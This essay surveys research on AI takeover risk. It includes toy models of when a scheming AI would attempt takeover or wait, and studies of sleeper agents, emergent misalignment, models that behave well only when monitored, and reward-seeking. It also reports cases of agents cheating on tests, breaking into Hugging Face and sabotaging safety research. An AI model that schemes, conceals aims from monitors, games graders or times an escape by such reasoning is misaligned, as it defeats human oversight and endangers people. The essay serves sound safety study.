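Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections, and crashes from that cause stop. Engineers also work to prevent crashes before any happen, by testing aircraft, building in redundancy and monitoring for unusual readings. They do not work out how to stop flying saucers from crashing, but if someone invents one, they will test it and fix its faults in the same way.

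He expects AI to go the same way, because the techniques that make a model more capable also make it do what its developers want. He sees no basic difference between telling an AI to write some code and telling it not to kill everyone. He also argues that AIs could watch one another, and that people would not have to understand how the AIs work inside. He suggests that dictatorships, which can already last, would last even longer if they could see their citizens' motives and desires.

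A reader commented on Decker's post that nobody yet has reliable tools for seeing an AI's motives. The reader also thought Decker had misjudged *AI 2040*, which proposes research on highly capable AIs that already exist. In Decker's comparison, the engineers would already have a flying saucer and would be asking for time to test it before anyone built a faster one.

Yudkowsky and Soares use aviation to argue the other way. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, part of their book's online supplement, they write that air traffic controllers take even small surprises seriously because several minor faults can combine into a disaster. They complain that AI companies see more and more warning signs and carry on. If so, Decker may be right about the method but wrong to expect AI companies to apply it as aviation does.

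A more basic difference between aeroplanes and scheming AIs is that metal fatigue does not depend on whether an inspector is looking. Scott Alexander made this point in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a parable that puts Decker in the AI's position.

Nicholas falls into Hell, where demons enslave him. They are very slow, and few of them are as clever as he is, but there are thousands of them and he can't fight them. They give him clerical work and beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape. After a while he stops making mistakes and stops trying to escape. Then he learns that the demons plan to make a million copies of him and of each of a dozen or so friends, so that humans will outnumber demons by about a thousand to one. The demons are also developing potions that will make the humans very strong and give them access to the source of the demons' power.

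Nicholas asks several demons how they will prevent a revolt. One says that beatings have always worked and that Nicholas hasn't tried to escape for months. Another refuses to speculate, saying that demons can learn to control strong slaves only by owning some. A third would make slave traders buy insurance. Nicholas finally asks whether the humans might obey only for as long as the demons can punish them. The demon hits him for asking and says that this solves the problem.

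The demons are right that Nicholas has stopped trying to escape, but he stopped because he would lose too much if an attempt failed. The first half of the case for AI fragility, that an AI has too much to lose from a failed attempt, therefore explains why the demons can learn so little from his good behaviour about what he will do later.

Collier's argument suggests that the demons could do better by going slowly. They might give the potion to one human and watch what he does. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, another response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly argues that a single instance of a roughly human-level AI could not take over the world, so people could study it safely even if billions of instances together would be dangerous. But if Nicholas were the only strong human among ten thousand demons, he would still have every reason to wait until the other humans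 were strong too. The demons would learn something from the experiment only if he misjudged his chances or if they could tell what he was thinking.

Decker could fairly object that Nicholas already wanted to be free when he arrived in Hell. The demons could only discourage him from acting on that wish, whereas training shapes an AI's aims from the start. Alexander expects this kind of objection and replies that nobody knows in detail what correction changes inside a model. A child punished by his parents for stealing biscuits may come to see that stealing is wrong, or he may only learn not to get caught. Alexander adds that developers sometimes reward models for high scores on tests that no one can pass honestly and penalise only the cheating they detect, which could teach a model to hide its cheating better.

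Alexander places AIs somewhere between people and aeroplanes. He points out that no aeroplane would do what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face together while trying to cheat on a test. He concedes that correction can sometimes produce real loyalty or virtue, and that some research suggests cheating learned on such tests does not immediately spread to other settings. His parable shows that a record of obedience doesn't rule out a later revolt, but it can't show how often AIs would turn out to be like Nicholas.

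### When lessons from weak systems carry over

Carlsmith's account of how to give AIs safe motives suggests that the iteration argument depends partly on developers being able to recognise failures. This becomes harder as AIs take on work that people do not understand. Carlsmith asks whether a giant team of average online workers could evaluate research in string theory, and human experts may one day be in much the same position when judging AIs' work. He thinks developers can tolerate some mistakes in evaluation, because an AI accidentally rewarded for cheating on a task will not necessarily try to take over the world.

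Humans have much less room for error in judging whether an AI is behaving well only to win their trust. Since a good enough schemer would pass their behavioural tests, they would need either a way to examine its reasoning or to catch weaker schemers first and learn how to prevent scheming in their successors. Carlsmith considers this the hardest part of the problem.

Even an AI that is not pretending could change when it gains new powers, as in Bostrom's example of the happy sponsor, so the reasons for its good behaviour would have to hold in the new situation too. People often make such judgements about one another. Carlsmith is quite confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. His confidence comes from knowing his friend's character, whereas the demons did not know Nicholas's. If an AI was not trying to deceive them, developers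 could look for similar evidence by increasing its powers in small, safe steps. They might let it manage a small budget, then a larger one, and see whether its conduct changed.

Finally, developers would need enough safe tests at each new level of ability. Carlsmith warns that safe tests become scarcer as AIs improve, unless people get better at restricting what the AIs can do. A system that was extremely good at manipulation, for instance, might be dangerous even to talk to. But if the first AI able to take over declined to do so, its developers would have meaningful evidence that their methods worked, and perhaps a very capable assistant to help align the next one.

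## How the chances add up over many rounds, and when an AI would try early

A small chance of takeover in each round can add up to a large one over many rounds. In each round of a simple model, AI systems take over with probability p, people respond decisively with probability h, or neither happens and the contest continues to another round. Nobody has measured p or h, so the values below are only illustrations.

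If p and h stay the same from round to round, the chance of eventual takeover is p/(p + h). To see why, call that chance V. The AI side wins the current round with probability p. With probability 1 − p − h, neither side wins and the chance of eventual takeover is still V. So V = p + (1 − p − h)V, which simplifies to V = p/(p + h).

If p is 1 per cent and h is 4 per cent, the chance of eventual takeover is 20 per cent and the contest lasts 20 rounds on average. If h is only 0.1 per cent, the chance rises to about 91 per cent, although no single round is more dangerous. With one round a year, the contest would then last about 91 years on average, and people might seem to be coping well for nearly all of that time.

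The chance of eventual takeover depends only on the ratio of p to h. Suppose developers make each round ten times safer, but people become ten times less likely to respond decisively because the rounds frighten them less. The chance is still 20 per cent, though a takeover would take longer to arrive.

People might also survive without ever responding decisively, if their defences keep improving. If h is zero and p starts at 5 per cent and halves each round, people have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ever. The risks from all the rounds (5 per cent, 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on) add up to 10 per cent, and the chance of ever losing cannot be larger than that total.

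The risk has to fall quickly, though. Suppose it is 1 in 20 in the first round, 1 in 21 in the second, 1 in 22 in the third, and so on. Every round is safer than the last, but people have only a 50 per cent chance of surviving 19 rounds and a 10 per cent chance of surviving 171. If the rounds never stop, people will eventually lose.

If AI systems improve faster than human defences, p rises instead. If p starts at 1 per cent and doubles each round, people have a 93 per cent chance of surviving the first three rounds but only a 49 per cent chance of surviving six. The seventh round carries a 64 per cent risk. People could therefore learn little from surviving the first few rounds unless they also knew whether p was rising or falling.

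### What the opposed views assume about p and h

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that p is close to zero for weak systems and close to one for a superintelligence, with few rounds in between. They also expect h to be low. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second. Any visible disaster would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say they had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

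They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. This matters because h depends on what people see. If the damage stays small until shortly before p becomes large, people may have no frightening rounds to respond to. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which also argues for halting the development of more capable general AI, similarly finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

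People who think the AI side is more fragile make one of two assumptions. Collier and others who hope for gradual progress expect many rounds with a low p, and think developers can use those rounds to lower p further. They don't need h to be high. Others expect a failed attempt to frighten people into stopping AI development, which requires a high h but doesn't require developers to learn how to make AI safe.

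These two hopes can conflict. A developer that repairs every fault quickly may lower p, but it may also persuade governments that nobody needs to do more.

### Why one round affects the next

The calculations so far treat each round as independent, like separate rolls of a die. Real rounds would be connected in several ways, some of which favour people.

Our uncertainty about p is one thing that connects the rounds. Suppose p is either 0.1 per cent in every round or 10 per cent in every round, with equal probability. The average risk is about 5 per cent. If people faced an independent 5 per cent risk 100 times, they would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving. But here they have about a 45 per cent chance, because there is a 50 per cent chance that they live in the safer world, where they would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all 100 rounds. Treating the average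 risk as independent in each round can therefore make the future look much worse than it is.

By the same reasoning, 20 rounds without a takeover would leave people about 89 per cent confident that they were in the safer world. That confidence would be misplaced if the AIs were waiting until they were stronger, because p would not stay the same. Success could also make people careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments, companies and the public could become complacent if developers seemed to have aligned a highly capable AI.

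*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population of AIs in which some variants are misaligned. An aligned variant gives people resources that a misaligned one keeps for its own goal, so caring about people leaves an AI with fewer resources. The monitors that try to detect misaligned variants come from the same population, so if a share z of that population is misaligned, the chance of detection falls from q₀ to q₀(1 − z).

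This produces a tipping point. Suppose monitors would catch and remove 80 per cent of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned, and that misaligned variants left in place make two copies for each copy of an aligned one. The misaligned share then shrinks as long as monitors catch more than half of the misaligned variants. Once three in eight AIs are misaligned, the detection rate drops to 50 per cent, and beyond that point the misaligned share grows. A round that leaves a few more misaligned variants undetected could be harmless well below the tipping point but disastrous near it.

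Uncooperative AI systems may reappear even after people remove them. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research group EleutherAI, models the workforce that builds future AI as competing pools of cooperative and uncooperative work. Cooperative development sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, so good outcomes require people to keep the uncooperative share low permanently. A decisive response would therefore need upkeep, which the simple model leaves out because it treats such a response as the end of the contest.

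A lost round can also weaken people before the next one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic caused with the help of AI, which might keep governments too busy to regulate AI while barely slowing its development. In the model, p would rise and h would fall.

### Whether to try now or wait

The value of p also depends on when an AI chooses to act. Most stories about scheming AIs assume that they wait. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a forum post, argues that waiting might be risky for an AI too. If the AI recognises this, it may try to seize power earlier, and with less ability, than we would otherwise expect.

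Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 50 per cent chance later. Its developer may replace it before then, so let s be the probability that it is still in place. If the AI values a takeover at 1 and everything else at 0, trying now is worth 0.05 and waiting is worth 0.5s. Trying now is therefore better for the AI if s is below 10 per cent. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months could make an attempt that will almost certainly fail.

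The answer can change if the AI expects its successors to share its aims. Suppose s is 8 per cent, and the AI values being replaced by such successors at 0.25. If it waits, it has an 8 per cent chance of making a later attempt, which would have a 50 per cent chance of success, and a 92 per cent chance of being replaced. Waiting is therefore worth 0.04 + 0.23 = 0.27. This ignores the small value of having successors if the later attempt fails.

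If people respond to a failed attempt only by replacing the AI, trying now is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.29, so the AI should try. But if half of failed attempts draw a decisive response that also removes the successors, trying now is worth only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.17, and the AI should wait.

| The AI's choice, when s is 8 per cent | Value if successors share its aims | Value if they do not |
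|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Try now, and failure draws no decisive response | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Try now, and failure draws a decisive response half the time | 0.17 | 0.05 |

In this example, the AI with like-minded successors doesn't try if it thinks a failed attempt has more than about a 7 per cent chance of provoking a decisive response. The AI in the right-hand column tries regardless of that risk, because it doesn't care about the successors that people would remove.

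A strong expected response therefore deters some of the clumsy attempts that would have warned people, but this may not make people safer. Suppose the value of 0.25 represents a one-in-four chance that the successors take over. The values in the middle column are then also the chances of a takeover. If people are ready to respond decisively half the time, they face a 17 per cent risk when the AI tries now and a 27 per cent risk when it waits. People would prefer it to try now, but the AI waits because that makes a takeover more likely.

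People would do best if the AI expected a weak response and then met a strong one. That would be hard to arrange, because governments can hardly prepare a worldwide halt in secret, and AI systems learn from what people publish. A more practical remedy is to find misaligned aims before an AI acts on them.

### What an AI gives up by trying

The calculation assigns no value to what the AI would get by behaving well. Carlsmith corrects this in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. He argues that many classic arguments about AI risk assume the AI could take over very easily, so it hardly needs to think about failure. When success is far from certain, the AI has to consider how bad failure would be and how much it could get by harmless means.

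Suppose an AI values a takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and its best harmless option at 0.2. It should try only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If it instead values a failed attempt at −0.2, the threshold rises to about 33 per cent. Developers could therefore discourage early attempts by making honest work more rewarding to the AI or by making failure worse for it.

Carlsmith adds that the AI may dislike some of the steps involved. An AI with several easy routes to power can avoid the ones that require it to lie or hurt people. If its only route involves deceiving its developers, a fairly rough aversion to deception might be enough to stop it. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes also has no reason to start a takeover that would take a year.

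Threats can also backfire if the AI expects people to move against it whatever it does, because it then has more reason to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to stop it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would rather cooperate with people who trust it, both peace and mutual attack are stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. If fighting is at least as good for the AI even when people trust it, only conflict is stable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

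An AI has a reason to behave if developers threaten to respond only after an attempt, but if they plan to replace it soon whatever it does, s falls and the AI has a reason to try early. In the example without like-minded successors, raising s from 8 to 12 per cent would increase the value of waiting from 0.04 to 0.06, so the AI would no longer try now. But this would also give a misaligned AI more time to become dangerous, and the chance that it eventually took over would rise from 5 to 6 per cent.

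### Kokotajlo's narrow range

In 2020 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave a different reason to expect few clumsy attempts. He thought only a narrow range of AI systems could do frightening damage in an attempt to take over the world but still fail. An AI in that range would probably realise it would fail, and wait. In the model, p would jump from almost 0 to almost 1, with few informative rounds in between.

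His example of a warning shot was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it. Kokotajlo did not find such cases very plausible. He thought there was about a 5 per cent chance that an AI in the narrow range would gamble on, say, a 1 per cent chance of success, perhaps because it had little to gain from waiting.

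He also used a strict definition, under which an event counted as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had doubted or dismissed the danger. A reply to his argument pointed out that by this standard even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot about worse pandemics.

According to the reply, there would be many visible failures short of an attempt to conquer the world. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate users, and AI soldiers would desert. Some would try to cover up what they had done. Such failures would be rare for any one system, but one would occasionally make headlines. The reply also cast doubt on whether the dangerous range is narrow, since many humans could kill or frighten a lot of people without being able to take over a country.

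Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He decided that the disagreement came mainly from his strict definition and that a series of smaller events could gradually persuade most sceptics.

However, the reply leaves open the possibility that the most dangerous systems will give no warning. Its writer thought developers would probably stamp out the other failures one by one until only patient, treacherous AIs remained. People would then have seen many AIs misbehave, but they would have to infer that an AI which had never misbehaved might still be planning to. If correction removes impatient AIs first, incidents could become rarer while the remaining misaligned AIs became harder to stop.

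The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more hopeful in 2016. According to LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, he argued that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become complicated to maintain. His scenario is sometimes called a "sordid stumble", as opposed to Bostrom's treacherous turn. If he is right, an AI that schemes early in its development should often give itself away. But an AI that does good work and merely keeps quiet about one aim has few lies to maintain.

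### Why the most overconfident AI attacks first

Kokotajlo's argument requires AIs in the dangerous range to recognise that they would fail. The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that at least some of them will get this wrong. The title refers to a video-game player who charges in while his teammates are still planning and ruins the attack.

titotal imagines 1,000 AIs that are secretly planning to take over. Each would need ten years of preparation to have, say, an 80 per cent chance of winning. They all estimate how long they need, and their estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. Most are roughly right, but the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate. In repeated simulations it usually arrives after about 3.8 years, and never close to the ten years required.

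The number of AIs makes a large difference to when the first attack comes. With ten, it most often comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. With three, there is a reasonable chance that it comes on time. This is because the first attack is on time only if no AI guesses too low. If each AI is equally likely to guess too low or too high, the chance of that is one in eight for three AIs and less than one in 1,000 for ten.

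In a second simulation, developers release the AIs over five years. Newer AIs make better estimates, and the time they need to prepare falls from ten years to one. But the older, less capable AIs have a head start. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature.

titotal warns readers not to treat these toy models as serious predictions, and also looks for cases in which they fail. When the releases stretch over 50 years and the preparation time falls from 100 years to one, the early AIs are still preparing when much better ones arrive, and the first attack succeeds. A starting time of 70 years makes the first attack premature again. The result also fails if an AI improves itself so quickly that it goes from harmless to unbeatable before any other AI attacks.

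The simulations also assume that the AIs' mistakes are independent. A thousand instances of one model would probably misjudge their chances in much the same way, so they might count as only one AI. titotal suggests counting different versions of a model separately, but those could also share many errors. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, the realistic number of independent AIs may be closer to ten than to 1,000, and it could be lower.

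A premature attack can still be dangerous, because an AI that attacks before reaching its 80 per cent target may still have some chance of winning. titotal expects AIs that forecast poorly to be bad at conquest too. That seems likely, but an AI could still be excellent at hacking and bad at judging when to stop.

One failed attack could prompt others. titotal suggests the remaining AIs might become desperate because they expect a security crackdown. In titotal's story, people catch an AI building a secret biological factory under a car plant, and several dozen apparently well-behaved AIs rebel as soon as the news breaks. This would reveal many misaligned systems at once, but it would also test human defences at the worst moment, as in Carlsmith's account of AIs that seek power within a short period without coordinating.

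### How well current models judge their chances

An AI that overestimates its chances is harder to deter. The AI discussed earlier, which has like-minded successors and expects a decisive response half the time, waits if it knows that its chance of success is 5 per cent. If it mistakenly believes the chance is above about 17 per cent, it tries, even though people's response would be the same.

Current models tend to overestimate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at given tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

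The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so their poor choices came mostly from inaccurate estimates. This fits titotal's argument, which depends on an AI making roughly rational decisions from inaccurate estimates. Barkan and colleagues also found that some models became less overconfident and made better decisions after experiencing failure, but others did not.

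*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a larger gap in AI agents that judged their work after finishing it. Agents using Google's Gemini predicted a 77 per cent success rate when the real rate was 22 per cent. If an AI overestimated a 5 per cent chance of takeover by the same factor of three and a half, its estimate would be 17.5 per cent, just enough to make it try in the example above.

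There is no reason to expect the same factor to apply. These experiments tested ordinary tasks, and prompting the agents to look for faults in their work made their estimates more accurate. Better models may lose much of this overconfidence, and developers have a commercial reason to reduce it because customers want agents that can detect their own failures. But an AI cannot practise taking over the world, so it would have less opportunity to correct its estimate of its chance of succeeding.

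An AI might also attempt a takeover that it knows is unlikely to succeed. titotal gives the example of an AI that values a takeover so highly that a one-in-a-million chance seems worthwhile. It could decide this even if it estimated its chances accurately, especially if it expected its developer to replace it soon. Some of the AI agents in the 2026 break-ins took risks when they had little to lose, though they were not attempting a takeover.

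But an AI that is willing to act on a small chance of success may gamble on waiting instead of trying early. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines a model that thinks it is very unlikely to escape or join a takeover but pretends to be aligned anyway because the possible gain is so large. He also describes a model at a less advanced company that expects a general AI uprising in a few years and behaves well in training so that it can take part.

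### Offering a misaligned AI a third choice

AIs that judge their chances accurately and have something to gain by waiting are the least likely to give people a warning. Some may never try to take power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes one such case, set in 2028. CoCo-Q, a misaligned AI that writes software for its developer, wants power but knows it is too weak to seize it. It finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none offers a good enough chance to justify the risk of getting caught.

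CoCo-Q quietly sabotages some safety research and otherwise does its job. There has been no major incident, so company leaders and governments see no reason to slow down. Later that year the company deploys a more capable misaligned successor, which eventually leads to a takeover. People never learn that CoCo-Q was misaligned, because the risk of getting caught deterred it from attempting a takeover itself.

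The proposal is to pay an AI like this to reveal itself. A company would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research and report the security flaws it had found. The foundation would keep most of the money invested until people could check that the AI had kept its side of the deal.

The earlier numbers can be used to work out which AIs might accept the deal. An AI whose successors do not share its aims values an immediate attempt at 0.05. If it thinks people are 60 per cent likely to keep their word, a promise worth 0.1 to it is enough, because 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is more than 0.05. An AI with like-minded successors values waiting at 0.27, so it would need a promise worth more than 0.45. The deal would also help people stop the successors it was counting on.

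Redwood Research mainly has in mind deals with weaker AIs, which have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. These AIs should be cheaper to satisfy, unless they want something people cannot accept. The main difficulty is that the AI has to trust people to pay. If it admits to being misaligned, it gives them valuable information before it can be sure of payment, and it has no legal standing to sue if they retrain it and keep the money.

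People would also have to trust the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that a commitment has to bind the AI even though it may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it, so people should make such arrangements while they still have leverage. Companies could start building a record now by keeping small promises they can fulfil immediately. Later models might learn about that record, including any broken promises, from their training data.

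## Whether retraining or replacing a caught model removes the problem

An AI loses little by being caught if its aim survives the developer's response, either in the same model or in the next one. Developers usually respond by retraining or replacing the model, and either can appear to work when it has not.

Suppose a company catches a coding model switching off the software that records its actions, and retrains it until it stops. The model may have lost whatever aim led it to do this. It may still have the aim but no longer act on it in the situations the training covered. Or it may have learned to switch off the software only when nobody will notice. If the company then replaces the model with one trained on the same data with the same rewards, the new model may acquire the same aim.

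These four outcomes can be called removal, suppression, concealment and recurrence. An engineer who checked only that the records were now complete could not tell removal from suppression or concealment.

| Outcome | What the AI side loses | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The aim, in that model | The model behaves well even in settings like the one that produced the fault, and when it believes nobody is watching |
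| Suppression | Most chances to act on the aim | The fault returns when a prompt resembles the original training |
| Concealment | Very little, and people lose a warning sign | The model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about who is watching or scoring it |
| Recurrence | One model, but not the lineage | A new model trained in the same way develops the same fault |

Researchers cannot observe a model's aims directly, so most of the evidence concerns behaviour. The outcomes can also overlap, since a model might lose most of a bad habit and hide the rest.

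### Faults that return with the right cue

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic deliberately built models with a hidden fault. These "sleeper agents" behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, then pursued a harmful objective. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the fault could survive standard safety training. In some cases, training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safer than they were.

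This was an early sign that retraining can fail, but the researchers had put the fault there themselves. In later work, in 2025, researchers fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a small set of examples, to write insecure code. The models then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this unintended spread emergent misalignment.

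*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retraining a misaligned model on good examples removes the problem. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions. When they also asked it to format its answers as code, as in the insecure-code training, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that cue. A GPT-4o never trained on the insecure code gave no misaligned answers even with the cue.

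The remedy therefore worked quite well. Only 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, even in the setting most likely to bring the fault back. But a developer who used only the standard questions would not have found the remaining misalignment, and at that rate a million answers would include about 4,100 misaligned ones.

The fault was much easier to trigger when the good and bad examples were mixed in one round of training. Even when 90 per cent of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code, less than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the coding cue, the figure was 25 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a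 fishing trip.

Mixed training of this kind is probably closer to what happens by accident at a large developer, where a few bad examples get in among many good ones. It is less like retraining a caught model, where the developer already knows about a fault and trains against it.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, another method developers use. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user asked for, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it, and then removes the instruction. After training on one dataset, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers to a question about its name. With inoculation, seven of ten models did this in at most 1 per cent of answers. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

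Some harmless instructions that shared a few words with the original cue also brought the Hitler persona back, as did some that meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour most strongly were the ones that put the model into an internal state closest to the one it had been in during training. If this holds for other faults, developers could first test the situations that produce the most similar internal states, but they would need to know which training had caused the fault.

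### How far a narrow fault spreads

Retraining is a bigger job if one bad habit has changed how the model behaves everywhere. Emergent misalignment suggests this can happen, and researchers have reproduced it in models of different sizes and from different developers. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the spread is unsettled. It also warns that the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A single rate also does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, since a model that gives bad medical advice may only have become worse at medicine.

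The spread is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some test questions drew much worse answers than others after the same narrow training. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's internal activity before that training. A fault therefore depends on the model as well as the training, and the same bad examples might do more damage in one model than in another.

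Most of these experiments trained models on written examples of bad behaviour. Developers worry at least as much about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model that finds a way to cheat learns to cheat, although no one showed it how. Alexander concedes on Astral Codex Ten that cheating learned this way may not immediately spread beyond similar tasks. If so, a developer might be able to repair the tasks and leave the rest of the model alone. Alexander is more worried about the combined effect of many training tasks that all push towards unintended aims than about one badly built test.

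### Good behaviour that depends on being watched

Concealment, unlike suppression and emergent misalignment, requires the model to know that someone is trying to correct it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training cannot prevent concealment, because training can penalise a model only for violations that someone or something notices. A rule such as "do not delete the records" therefore becomes a penalty for getting caught deleting them. A model that always obeys the rule and a model that obeys it only when it might get caught receive the same penalties, so training does not favour the first.

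To show that a model behaves well when unobserved, people would have to observe it. A model that behaves well when it seems to be alone may have recognised the test.

The argument is right about the rewards, but rewards are not the only thing that shapes a model. An experiment in *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) shows how the problem can arise and why it might not.

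The researchers began with Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download. They used about 11,000 synthetic documents and several hundred example tasks to give it four traits: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as a means to that end, a tendency to judge risks by the evidence, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of this material included instructions to behave differently when someone was watching.

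The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the model follow business rules that conflicted with helping the user. One rule required a sales assistant to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one. Another required a programming assistant to do less careful work for users who did not pay. Every training session was monitored, so a model that broke the rules only when unmonitored would have earned the same reward as one that always followed them.

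Before the reinforcement learning, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when it was monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. When the monitored model followed a rule, its written reasoning considered the consequences of oversight in 2 to 26 per cent of cases before the training and 92 to 100 per cent after it.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also trained a control model with the same reinforcement learning, but without first giving it the four traits. In two of the three tasks, its behaviour did not come to depend on monitoring. In the third it did to some extent, but because the model was following the policy rather than reasoning about oversight. The rewards did not encourage the control model to obey when unwatched any more than they did the model with the traits, so something else must have led it to generalise as a developer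 would want.

A caught model resembles the model with the implanted aim more than it resembles the control. By the time a developer discovers its misaligned aim, it already has a reason to treat correction as an obstacle. Training that would have made a fresh model honestly obedient might then make the caught model obey only while someone is watching.

The results of this experiment may not generalise far. The researchers chose the wording of requests partly because it brought out reasoning of this kind. The result held fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The habit carried over between the three tasks, but it did not extend to self-preservation on a separate test. The model's aim was also benign, since it broke the rules to give users better service. Even so, a developer would have lost control over whether its model followed company policy.

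A simpler form of concealment involves no reasoning about oversight. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on an AI's answers made it better at convincing human judges that its answers were correct, without making them correct more often. They add that penalising a model for evading oversight can teach it to produce outputs that get past the monitor. An overseer could mistake this for progress, as would the demons in Alexander's parable, who beat Nicholas for asking about a revolt.

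### Telling apart models that behave alike

If an honest model and a model that optimizes only for a good score behave identically, researchers can try to change the model's beliefs about how people will score it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained these versions to be capable but had not yet given them safety training, so they differed from the o3 that the public used.

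The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one on documents describing a world in which the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

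Late in training, the copy of the model that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Whether the model kept its promise had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, although the training was meant only to improve its abilities.

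The comparison also shows that an ordinary honesty test could mislead. Among the copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the later model broke fewer promises than the earlier one. From those two figures alone, a developer would have concluded that further training had made the model more honest. But the other copy shows that much of this honesty depended on the belief that the grader rewarded it.

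The method partly addresses the view of Baum and colleagues that no behavioural test can show that a model behaves well when unobserved. Researchers only need to change the model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes with them, so they don't have to hide from it. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to an open-weight model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

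The test is imperfect because some models recognised the choice between grader and user as a test and picked the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. It also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. One model might seek approval for its own sake, and another might seek it only to avoid retraining while it pursues a different goal. Both would follow the grader while it had power over them. If the grader lost that power, the model with the different goal would have no further reason to behave, and nobody knows what the approval-seeking model would do.

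Apollo Research and OpenAI ran into a related problem in 2025, when they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Højmark and colleagues note that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. They suggest that such a model may learn what people reward in particular settings without its goals changing. Bengio and colleagues write that early efforts to detect and reduce such behaviour have reduced it but not eliminated it. They also report that o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning during these evaluations that it might be in a test.

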